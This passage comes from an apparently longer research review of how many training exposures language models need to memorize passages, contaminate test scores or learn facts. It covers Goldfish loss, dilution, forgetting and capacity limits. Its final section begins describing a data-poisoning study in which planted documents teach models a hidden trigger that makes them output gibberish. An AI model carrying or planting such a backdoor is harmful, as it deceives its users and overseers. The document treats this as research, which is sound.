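Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found the same ratio by testing recitation. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2 percent of which came from Project Gutenberg, a collection of out-of-copyright books. They planted excerpts of 8,192 tokens in groups of 500. The excerpts in each group appeared in the training data a different number of times, between 1 and 128.

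Their main measure was Rouge-L, which *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) had also used to measure memorization. Rouge-L finds the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in the model's output and the original, allowing gaps, and divides its length by that of the original. Perfect recitation scores 1, while two unrelated book passages score about 0.18 because they share common words.

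Substantial recitation began at about 64 exposures in the smallest model, 32 in the middle one and 16 in the largest. After 64 exposures, Rouge-L was 0.52 with 1 billion parameters and 0.89 with 8 billion. The largest model could reproduce 8,000 tokens without error from the first 50 tokens of an excerpt for 46 of the 500 excerpts after 32 exposures, and for 248 after 128. The smallest model's best result was 7,000 tokens of one excerpt after 128 exposures.

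Xu and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might memorize a passage after only two or three exposures. Extending the exchange rate to that size gives about four. Both estimates are weak because they extrapolate from three models to one nearly nine times the size of the largest, and a model that big would normally train on a far larger corpus.

### Planted books in a large training run

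Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, planted the same kind of excerpts in the training data of two Swiss open models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens. The excerpts again appeared between 1 and 128 times. On average, neither model reproduced them word for word at any count, although the earlier experiment suggested that both would reproduce many of the most repeated ones. In the larger model, Rouge-L was 0.178 for excerpts absent from its training data and 0.188 for those with 128 exposures.

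The developers credit the Goldfish loss, a training objective that skips about 2 percent of the tokens. A hash of the preceding 50 tokens determines which tokens to skip, so they are the same each time the passage appears. These tokens still serve as context for later ones, but the model is never trained to predict them. To reproduce 500 tokens word for word, it would have to predict about ten skipped tokens from its general knowledge of language. If it had a 50 percent chance of getting each one right, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

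It is less clear how much of the result is due to the Goldfish loss, because there is no comparison model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens with the ordinary loss. Xu and colleagues did make this comparison on their smaller corpus. After 128 exposures, their 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most excerpts with the ordinary loss and stayed below 0.4 with the Goldfish loss. So the method works, but the even lower scores in Apertus may be partly due to the amount of other text it was trained on.

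A low Rouge-L score can also mean that the model is writing badly. Under greedy decoding, the Apertus models tended to produce repetitive text, which matches the original poorly even if the model has memorized it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore reran the test with randomly sampled tokens. This made the text about as varied as the books, but the scores stayed at the level of unrelated text.

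Of the 10,672 excerpts, 22 scored 0.7 or more. All 22 came from famous texts, including the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. The web data already contained other copies of these texts, often with different line breaks. A different line break changes the hash, which changes which tokens are left out of training, so the model could train on every token across the different versions. These excerpts also appeared in the data far more often than the planted count.

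Some tables, recipe lists and contents pages also scored high. The developers consider these false positives, because a model that has learned the template can match much of the page without having memorized it.

### Whole copies of a test

A test whose answers are in the training data measures memory instead of skill. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) using MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with written solutions. They added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole set to the pretraining data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters, and trained a separate model for each number of copies.

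Models trained on up to 10 copies of a test solved hardly more of its problems than models trained without it. Scores jumped at around 100 copies, but the models were reciting solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models they tested, which were trained on up to 316 copies, solved at most 0.04 percent of them.

Recitation also got much worse when the models chose tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. At high doses, this cut scores by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model with 316 copies, accuracy fell by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 percent on solutions of 400 tokens. The product formula predicts this pattern, because small uncertainties at each token compound over a long solution.

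By contrast, a single copy of the test set in the training data was enough to bring the loss of almost every model below the limit that the researchers estimate for unlimited computing power without the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues say that this may contradict the finding by Huang and colleagues that models don't memorize a passage after one exposure. The two results are compatible, because a model's loss on a passage can fall without the model being able to recite it. The models may also have learned how MATH solutions are usually written, which would lower the loss on all of them. Hubble's perturbed models show such an effect, with a lower loss than the standard models even on biographies that had zero copies in the training data.

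The jump at 100 copies shouldn't be used as a general threshold. These models are tiny by current standards, and 100 copies of the test made up about 2 percent of the largest model's training data, a far greater share than any single text normally has.

### Reading a count of 1, 10 or 100

For distinctive prose and a model trained with the ordinary loss on roughly 100 to 500 billion tokens, the experiments support these expectations:

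| Exposures | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No trace that a test of one passage could detect | At most a slightly lower loss, visible only as an average over many passages |
| 10 | Slightly lower loss; recitation very unlikely | Clearly lower loss on average; occasional short stretches, and some details if the prompt contains all the text before them |
| 100 | Lower loss on most passages; partial recitation, rarely without errors | Lower loss on practically all passages; many come out word for word, some at great length |

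If a model recites a passage that it shouldn't according to the table, the most likely reason is that the copies were undercounted. For well-known or templated text, it makes sense to look for near-duplicates before trusting a low count. Corpus size, the timing of the copies and batch size also affect memorization. Hubble's models memorized less when the corpus was larger or the copies came early. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the largest batches raised Rouge-L by up to 0.15 over the smallest batches for the most repeated excerpts.

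The position of the passage can matter even more. Xu and colleagues got the best recitation when the excerpt was at the very start of the text the model processed at one time and the prompt began there too. Recitation dropped sharply when the prompt began slightly further into the excerpt. They then trained models with 4,000 tokens of changing, unrelated text in front of the repeated part. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model's average loss on that part was 1.3, compared with 4.4 after one exposure, but Rouge-L was still 0.18. A paragraph that many websites quote in the middle of long pages may therefore be much harder to extract than you would expect from its count.

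Failing to extract a passage with a single prompt is also weak evidence that the model can't reproduce it. Longer prompts worked better on GPT-Neo, but Xu and colleagues' smaller models recited best when prompted with just 50 tokens from the very beginning. For a passage with a borderline count, a developer should try several prompt lengths and starting points, and also compute the loss.

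## Judging how many mentions a fact needs before a model can use it

A model will learn to recite a sentence if it sees enough copies, but it usually also needs to see the fact in different wordings before it can answer questions about it. Estimates of how many mentions this takes range from about twenty to tens of thousands, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

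Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated the two abilities using biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, always in that order. The researchers pretrained small models on these biographies alone, then trained them to answer questions about half of the people, such as where someone was born. They then asked the models the same questions about the other half.

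A model with 124 million parameters memorized the biographies after 540 passes. When reciting them, it got the first token of each detail right more than 99 percent of the time. But it correctly answered only about a tenth of the questions about the other half, and most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A model with 682 million parameters failed the same way after 1,350 passes, so extra repetition didn't solve the problem.

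Varied wording did. The researchers kept the training settings the same and changed only the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer right after the name, and succeeded only at the word just before the employer. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything that came earlier, including the birth date and the university, which a question containing only the name doesn't supply. In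 the model trained on five shuffled biographies per person, where only the name always came before the employer, the classifier could read nearly all six details as soon as the name was complete.

A model can still sometimes use a fact that it has seen in only one wording. When the pretraining data also contained questions and answers about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even though each of them had only one biography. Recall also improved for people with one biography when other people in the data had several. Web data contains many questions and many people with multiple biographies, so a model trained on it should do better with a rarely reworded fact than these models did.

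### Paraphrases in models trained on web text

Wei and colleagues tested this with two extra Hubble models, one of each size, trained on 100 billion tokens of mostly web text. For these models, the researchers replaced identical copies of an invented biography with the same number of paraphrases written by another language model. A program checked that every paraphrase still contained all the details.

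Whether exact copies or paraphrases worked better depended on the prompt. When the prompt contained the whole biography except for one detail, and the model had to choose that detail from a list, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies was right every time, while the one trained on paraphrases was right 89 percent of the time. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better if the facts had appeared many times in training. The smaller paraphrase model could choose details from a list but couldn't produce them itself. So paraphrases help most with the kind of question a real user would ask, if the model is large enough.

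Wei and colleagues also planted reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but both models scored at chance on the original versions, possibly because they couldn't handle the format. The standard 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text scored only 28 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. A model like that may be able to recite the answer to a question it has memorized but not use the same information to answer a new version of the question.

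### Document counts and correct answers

The best-known evidence from natural text is a 2022 study by Kandpal and colleagues, who counted the documents that name both a quiz question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of the questions that had about 10 such documents and more than 55 percent of those that had about 10,000. Only about a third of these documents actually answered the question.

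Models struggled with questions about rare facts because they lacked the information. The questions themselves were, if anything, easier than the others. When people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, they did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Language models showed the same pattern when they received the right paragraph in the prompt.

The researchers also ran a causal test. They took 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every matching document from the web corpus C4, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on what was left. This model did much worse than one trained on all of C4 on questions that originally had many matching documents. The two models differed little on questions with few matching documents, because the model trained on all of C4 couldn't answer those either.

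This shows that the documents matter, but it doesn't show how many a model needs, because the researchers always deleted all of them. The deletions removed 30 percent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps. That made it slightly worse in general, which may account for a small part of the drop.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents. Extending the trend for BLOOM produced an estimate of more than $10^{18}$ parameters, although the paper's introduction gives $10^{15}$. Neither number is a useful forecast today, because the trend came from models trained on the same few hundred billion tokens. Developers now train on tens of trillions, so a fact that had 50 mentions can have thousands.

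### Frequent and rare facts in four architectures

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on the same 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. The models covered four architectures and had between 172 and 432 million parameters. For each fact, the researchers counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, including mentions by alias. They then put every possible answer into a full sentence, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and checked whether the model gave the correct sentence the highest probability.

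The models scored between 79 and 89 percent on facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and between 26 and 33 percent on facts with fewer. Size mattered mainly for the rarer facts, where the larger model of each architecture beat the smaller one. A small model got the best score on the frequent facts. Llama, the design that many open models use, did best on the rarer facts at both sizes.

The figure of 1,024 is only where the researchers split the data, and accuracy doesn't jump there. They fitted a smooth curve for the chance of a correct answer after $x$ mentions:

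$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$, which describes how efficiently a model learns, ranged from 0.084 to 0.120. For the best model, the curve gives an accuracy of 12 percent with no mentions, 34 percent with 10, 49 percent with 100 and 62 percent with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in mentions removes only about a quarter of the remaining errors.

However, the curve underestimates accuracy on common facts. The same model scored 85 percent on facts with at least 1,024 mentions, a level the curve doesn't reach until about 3 million mentions. Most facts in the test are rare, so they largely determine the fit. It is also unclear whether the results carry over to models with billions of parameters.

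### When a relation becomes linear inside the model

Another way to measure learning is to look at how the model computes an answer. As it processes "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer represents "Miles Davis" as a long list of numbers, $s$. The last layer produces another list, $o$, which determines the next word, "trumpet". Many complicated steps lie between the two. For some relations, though, one simple formula approximates all of them:

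$$o \approx Ws + b$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every musician. If the formula works, the model represents the relation *linearly*. One test uses the formula to work out how to change $s$ so that the model answers "guitar" instead. Causality is the fraction of these edits that succeed.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured this for about two dozen relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. They also counted how often each subject and answer occurred together in the training data, and averaged these counts for each relation. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average passed a certain level:

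| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, it didn't matter when the relation reached this level. Common relations were already linear after 41 billion of the roughly 2 trillion training tokens. The effect of model size is uncertain because there were only three models.

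A model can recall a fact that has far fewer mentions than the thresholds of 1,000 to 4,000. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of the stars in the test, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. Causality for this relation was just 44 percent. The thresholds indicate when one formula works for a whole relation, which matters for editing or steering a model, but they are a poor guide to whether the model can answer a question. They are also averages, so a relation can pass the threshold while many of its individual facts remain rare.

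Merullo and colleagues also used the link to estimate how often a name appeared in training from how linear its relations are. This method requires access to the model's internals but not to its training data. A predictor fitted on OLMo-7B estimated the counts for GPT-J to within a factor of ten in 65 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for a predictor based on the model's probabilities. Individual estimates can be very wrong. For Princess Diana, who appeared 27,094 times, the predictor estimated 5,826 when the researchers used Prince William as the subject and 131 when they used Prince Harry. For pairs of names, the predictor was hardly better than guessing the average.

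### How many facts fit into a model

Even a fact with plenty of mentions has to share the model's parameters with everything else. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge those parameters can hold, using the same kind of invented biographies and counting knowledge in bits. Picking one employer out of 263 takes $\log_2 263 \approx 8$ bits. A model that gives the right employer a probability of 100 percent has stored all 8 bits. At 50 percent, it has stored one bit less, and if it gives all 263 employers equal probability, it has stored none.

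All the details about one person come to 47.6 bits. If $N$ is the number of people, $P$ the number of parameters and $\ell$ the average number of bits still missing per person, the model stores about

$$R \approx \frac{N\,(47.6 - \ell)}{P}$$

bits per parameter, leaving aside the small cost of remembering the names.

After 1,000 exposures to each person in varied wording, the best models stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and their shape hardly affected how much they stored per parameter. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs. Compressing the trained model to 8 bits per parameter barely reduced its capacity, but compressing it to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits of information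 per parameter.

A register of 30 million people contains 30 million × 47.6 bits, or about 1.43 billion bits. For a model with 1 billion parameters, that is about 1.43 bits per parameter.

- **With 1,000 exposures per person**, the register should fit. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models learned their data almost perfectly as long as it needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. At about 75 tokens per biography, this would take 2.25 trillion tokens of training.
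- **With 100 exposures per person**, the model can store about 1 billion bits, or 70 percent of the register. The training would take only 225 billion tokens. The 70 percent could be complete knowledge of some people or partial knowledge of everyone, since the capacity figure doesn't distinguish between them.

But these models trained only on biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of useless text for every useful one, the capacity for useful knowledge at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. The model in the example would then store about 50 million bits, equivalent to about 1 million complete entries out of 30 million. Models stored slightly less knowledge from 1,000 exposures mixed with useless text than from 100 exposures without it. Putting a special token in front of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2, which suggests that models can learn to give more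 capacity to useful sources.

Capacity is probably not the main obstacle to a large model learning a rare fact. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. If the model fails to learn a fact mentioned 20 times, the more likely reason is that 20 exposures scattered among trillions of other tokens have too little effect on its weights.

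### Adjusting the count until the model learns

All these studies fixed the number of mentions and then measured what the model had learned. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) instead set a target for how well a model should know some invented facts and used a program to determine how often to show them.

This was one of ten experiments in a single training run, because pretraining a separate model for each would have cost too much. The main model was a version of OLMo 2 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 210 billion tokens, 1.8 percent of which were replaced with data for the experiments. To check whether the experiments affected each other, the researchers continued training a partly trained model with a large amount of one experiment's data added, then measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant effects. The full run also reproduced results from five earlier studies,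 and the finished model scored within half a percentage point of a comparison model on questions unrelated to the experiments.

For the experiment on facts, the researchers took four texts about invented subjects and had another language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to the right answers to 16 questions. The target for this probability rose steadily from 0 to 0.08 over the run. The program doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training if the probability was more than 5 percent below the target, and halved the number if the probability was more than 5 percent above it. This caused large swings, so the researchers later limited how much the number could change at once.

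At the end, the probability was 0.05, and the model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly. The program had inserted 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million per text, which is about 0.003 percent of the training data. The paper reports tokens instead of mentions, but if a paraphrase has 200 tokens, 6.5 million tokens is more than 30,000 exposures.

This number is very high for such a modest result, and it shouldn't be read as the minimum. The program inserted text from the start of the run onward, so much of the text replaced what the model had forgotten. It also inserted less whenever the model got ahead of the schedule. A developer who cared only about the final result could probably get it with far fewer exposures near the end of the run. The researchers also point out that the paraphrases, which came from a small model, may be less informative than natural text.

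### Facts that appear exactly once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues use the number of facts mentioned only once in the training data to put a lower limit on a model's error rate. The paper builds on earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

The argument relies on an old result in statistics, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a corpus contains $N$ statements of people's birthdays, drawn at random, and person $i$ accounts for a fraction $p_i$ of all such statements in the world. The expected fraction of the corpus that consists of people mentioned exactly once is

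$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

The chance that the next statement concerns somebody the corpus has never mentioned is

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{N}$$

In a large corpus, the share of statements that are the only mention of a fact is practically equal to the share of new statements whose facts aren't in the corpus. If 2,000 of 10,000 birthday statements are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20 percent of new statements will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A model can't work out a birthday from other information, so if it has to give a date for these people, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. Its error rate on birthdays will therefore be at least about 20 percent, even if it remembers everything it was trained on.

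Facts mentioned only once in the corpus can be used to estimate how much is missing from it. This doesn't imply that a model gets those facts wrong, or that two mentions are enough to learn a fact.

It depends on several assumptions. The facts must be arbitrary, so that nothing else in the corpus helps the model guess them. The questions must resemble the training data in how often they ask about each person. The model must answer the questions, and it must be roughly calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies, which pretraining encourages.

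The last assumption is the easiest to reject. Answering "I don't know" is not an error, so the limit applies only to models that guess. Kalai and colleagues agree, and argue that models keep guessing after post-training because most tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer. They propose penalizing wrong answers more heavily.

Many facts aren't arbitrary either. For example, the standard Hubble models never trained on the invented biographies but could often guess a person's nationality from the name. For facts like this, the limit is lower or disappears.

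Copying on the web causes a different problem. If 50 websites repeat one press release, each of its facts has 50 mentions but only one independent source. The fraction of facts with a single mention then underestimates how much is missing. In any case, a model that answers every question will usually have an error rate far above the limit, because the argument assumes perfect memory and the experiments in this section show that models fail on many facts with dozens of mentions.

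### Why the thresholds are so far apart

| Count | What the researchers counted | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies of a test question with its answer (Wei and colleagues) | Score slightly higher on such questions in three test sets |
| About 21 | Average co-occurrences of a star and its constellation (Merullo and colleagues) | Name the constellation for 84% of stars, after five examples |
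| 10 to 10,000 | Documents naming both subject and answer (Kandpal and colleagues) | Answer 25%, rising to over 55%, of quiz questions |
| 100 | Biographies of a person in varied wording (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Store about 1 bit per parameter |
| 1,000 | The same | Store about 2 bits per parameter |
| 1,024 or more | Sentences naming both subject and answer (Christoph and colleagues) | Choose the right answer 79 to 89% of the time |
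| 1,000 to 4,000 | Average co-occurrences for a whole relation (Merullo and colleagues) | Compute the relation by one linear formula |
| Perhaps 30,000 | Paraphrases of one text, estimated from 6.5 million tokens (*Train Once, Answer All*) | Answer 25% of questions without examples |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from how the model is tested. Choosing an answer from a list is easier than producing it, and examples in the prompt help by showing the model what kind of answer to give. Studies also differ in what they count as a mention. A document that names a star and its constellation may not state how they are related, while every biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's data states every fact.

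Larger models need fewer mentions. OLMo-1B needed about four times as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B before it represented relations linearly. The trade-off between model size and repetition is similar for verbatim memorization, but two comparisons are too few to establish a general rule.

Wording can matter more than either. A model trained on hundreds of identical copies of each biography could not answer most questions, but five versions of each were enough to fix this. A raw count doesn't show this difference, so a developer should also check how many of the mentions are near-duplicates.

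The number of possible answers also matters. There are only 88 constellations, so choosing one takes at most 6.5 bits and a model can often make a good guess, whereas a person's employer could be any of millions of companies. Facts also compete with each other and with the rest of the corpus, as the capacity experiments with useless text showed. In some experiments, models suddenly start learning from a source once it reaches a certain share of the data.

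A developer who uses one of these thresholds therefore needs to count mentions the same way the study did. For Aruba and its capital, the co-occurrence count of 44,341 can be compared with the 1,000 that Merullo and colleagues found for OLMo-7B, because they also counted passages that contain both names. The much smaller number of passages that state the fact would be the right one to compare with the 100 or 1,000 biographies in the capacity experiments.

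## Number of copies, share of the corpus and time of exposure

Suppose a fact has 1,000 exposures in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, and the developer trains the next model on 20 trillion tokens in which the fact still has 1,000 exposures. Its share of the corpus is now a tenth of what it was, and about ten times as much other text comes between the exposures and after the last one. The effect on the new model's knowledge of the fact depends largely on the model's size. A model no larger than the old one will probably know the fact less well because of the smaller share, but if the model has grown along with the corpus, the count is a much better guide to how well it knows the fact.

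### The same copies in a larger corpus

*Dilution* means that a model learns less from a fixed number of exposures when developers add more of other data. In Hubble, Wei and colleagues tested this directly by planting the same texts the same number of times in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test of the 8-billion-parameter models, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. They recommend combining dilution with deduplication to protect sensitive data.

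In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had already found the same effect with test questions. They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on web text and planted questions from seven multiple-choice tests, with the answers, at random positions. Some questions had 4 copies, others 12, 36 or 144, and 10,000 had none. The difference in accuracy between planted and unplanted questions measures how much the copies inflated the score. They measured the length of training in multiples of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla recommends as the best use of a fixed computing budget.

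In the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised accuracy by 18 percentage points after twice the Chinchilla amount of training, but made no measurable difference after 15 times that amount. The copies had a larger effect in larger models. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, 4 copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest model and by 20 points in the largest.

*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment with its model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Accuracy rose by about 1 point with 4 copies and 19 points with 144. Bordt and colleagues' model of about the same size, trained on only the Chinchilla amount, gained 16 points from 4 copies and 43 points from 144. The two models differ in design, training text and question format, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that dilution can almost eliminate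 the effect of a few copies while only weakening the effect of many.

### Early and late copies

A larger corpus also changes when the exposures happen. To study timing separately, Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter Hubble models on 100 billion tokens each, and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, although earlier versions of the same model had. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorized them more than a model trained on the same copies spread over the whole run. It is therefore advisable to put sensitive texts early in training.

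To see how the effect wears off, Bordt and colleagues planted the questions early in the training of a small model, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount, and then continued with clean text. After one more Chinchilla amount, scores on all the planted questions were still inflated. After five more, even 144 copies made no difference to accuracy. *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the experiment and found that 144 copies still had a small effect after the same relative amount of clean training, so the effect of very frequent items may not disappear completely.

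The clean text has to be new for forgetting to continue. When Bordt and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the forgetting stopped partway. Models trained for many epochs on a small corpus may therefore keep early material that a model trained on fresh text would lose.

The same thing happens in larger models, but more slowly. Training a partly trained OLMo-7B on four copies of each question in four tests raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Another 25,000 steps of ordinary training, 13 percent of what remained, removed 87 percent of that gain. OLMo-1B lost its gain along a curve of the same shape, but OLMo-7B, which has 5.9 times as many parameters, needed 5.9 times as many tokens to lose as much of the gain.

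Part of the forgetting comes from *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, the fraction of an adjustment made at step $t_1$ that is still directly present at step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

With $\gamma = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, for example, about 5 percent is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models always forgot faster than this, even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues therefore use the formula to estimate a rough upper limit on what remains in models too large for such experiments. By this estimate, OLMo-7B has forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data, and Llama 3 405B, a much larger open model, has forgotten the first 10 percent. The estimate is only a rule of thumb, because early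 text also affects how a model learns from later text.

### Reminders

A developer can help a model retain some of what it learned early in training by repeating a little of that text later. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on two bodies of text in sequence, such as program code and then English. In the second half of training, every fourth step used the first text. When the researchers left out this repetition in a side experiment with 100-million-parameter models, some of the models largely forgot the first text.

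A quarter of the steps is a large share to spend on reminders of the first text, and these reminders also made the second text harder to learn. The paper's main result is that using samples of the later text in 30 percent of the steps from the beginning helped models learn that text better. In the runs without reminders, this also reduced forgetting of the first text.

The reminders can also come from text the model generates itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had a model generate text, then trained it on something new while penalizing it for changing its predictions on the generated text. This nearly eliminated forgetting, except in models with little spare capacity. A developer can therefore prolong the effect of early text without adding exposures to it, and searching the corpus would not reveal this.

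### What each exposure adds and how it fades

Chang and colleagues measured both parts of this process, the gain from an exposure and the later loss. They inserted invented passages into OLMo's training. Some appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, some appeared in ten different wordings, and others appeared only once.

The gain is the rise in the log probability of a correct answer shortly after an exposure. It was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. So models don't seem to get better at picking up new facts as training goes on. They know more facts later because they have accumulated more gains.

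To describe the loss, Chang and colleagues calculated $R(t)$, the fraction of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak. It follows

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

They call this a power law, although the formula is logarithmic, so a model loses as much between 10 and 100 steps as between 100 and 1,000. For exact sentences, at the middle of the range of checkpoints they tested, the constant $a$ was 0.25 after identical copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical copies produced a larger gain at first, but it faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two gains were about equal.

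The point where the line reaches zero would be the longest gap between exposures at which gains can still build up. Chang and colleagues estimated this point by extending the line beyond their data, so its position is uncertain. When they cut the batch size to a sixteenth, the estimated point came dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens.

A calculation with invented numbers shows when dilution matters. Suppose each exposure adds 1 point to a model's score for a fact. After $t$ steps of other text, $1 - 0.2\log_{10}t$ points remain, so each tenfold increase in $t$ removes another 0.2 points, and nothing is left after 100,000 steps. The final score is the sum of the points remaining from all exposures. The table gives this score for evenly spaced exposures, with the last one a full interval before the end.

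| Steps in the whole run | 100 exposures in total | One exposure every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.7 | 86 |

In the middle column, the number of exposures is fixed. Lengthening the run from 1,000 to 10,000 steps cuts their share of the data to a tenth but lowers the score by only about two fifths, because the model still retains something from the whole run. Lengthening it from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps lowers the score by more than nine tenths. In the right-hand column, the share is fixed. The score rises with the number of exposures in short runs, but stops rising once the run is longer than the time the model retains an exposure.

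So the count matters most in runs that are short compared with how long the model retains what it learns, and the share matters most in longer runs. The same rule reproduces Hubble's results on timing. In a run of 100,000 steps, 100 exposures give a score of about 1 if they all come in the first quarter, 8 if they are spread out and 20 if they all come in the last quarter.

### A share below which models learn almost nothing

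In the calculation, a smaller share always means a somewhat lower score. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) reports a much sharper change. The researchers mixed biographies of invented people, reworded at every exposure, with web text and trained Pythia models on the mixture. After 32 billion tokens, a model with 70 million parameters knew almost nothing about the 320,000 people in the biographies when these made up 25 percent of its data or less. From 30 percent upward, its accuracy rose steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of four times as many people, knew almost nothing at 30 percent but answered 80 percent of the questions correctly at 40 percent. Similar jumps appeared in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

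Longer training barely helped below the critical share. At a 20 percent share, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long and the larger one 4 times as long. The models saw each biography hundreds or thousands of times, but accuracy stayed near zero. By contrast, 100 exposures were enough to store a good deal in the capacity experiments with biographies alone.

Above the threshold, accuracy still depended on the number of exposures. As the share fell from 80 to 40 percent, the number of training steps needed for a given accuracy rose in inverse proportion, so the model needed about the same number of exposures each time. Below 40 percent, the number of steps rose much faster, and at 25 percent it was more than twice what even an exponential curve predicted.

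The explanation that Gu and colleagues propose is competition for capacity. A simplified version goes like this. Suppose the loss on web text for a model of capacity $M$ is $C + A M^{-\alpha}$. One more unit of capacity spent on web text lowers the loss by about $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. Spending it on a fact with share $f$ lowers the overall loss by some amount $bf$. A model that minimizes its loss will store the fact only if

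$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{b}\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The critical share therefore falls as a power of the model's size. A large model has capacity left for rarer things once it has learned the most useful patterns in web text, whereas a small model always has something more useful left to learn. Gu and colleagues confirmed the power law with their invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia.

Each fact's share of the corpus matters here, not the share of the whole collection. Randomly removing some of the people from the training data led models to memorize significantly more biographies, because the remaining people appeared more often. Rewriting the facts more compactly also helped, because it fit more exposures into the same number of tokens.

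### 250 documents in models of every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the effect of a fixed number of documents did not decline as models grew and were trained on more data, which suggests that the documents' share of the corpus is not all that matters. They planted documents that teach a model a hidden fault. The model writes normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt, and then it produces gibberish.

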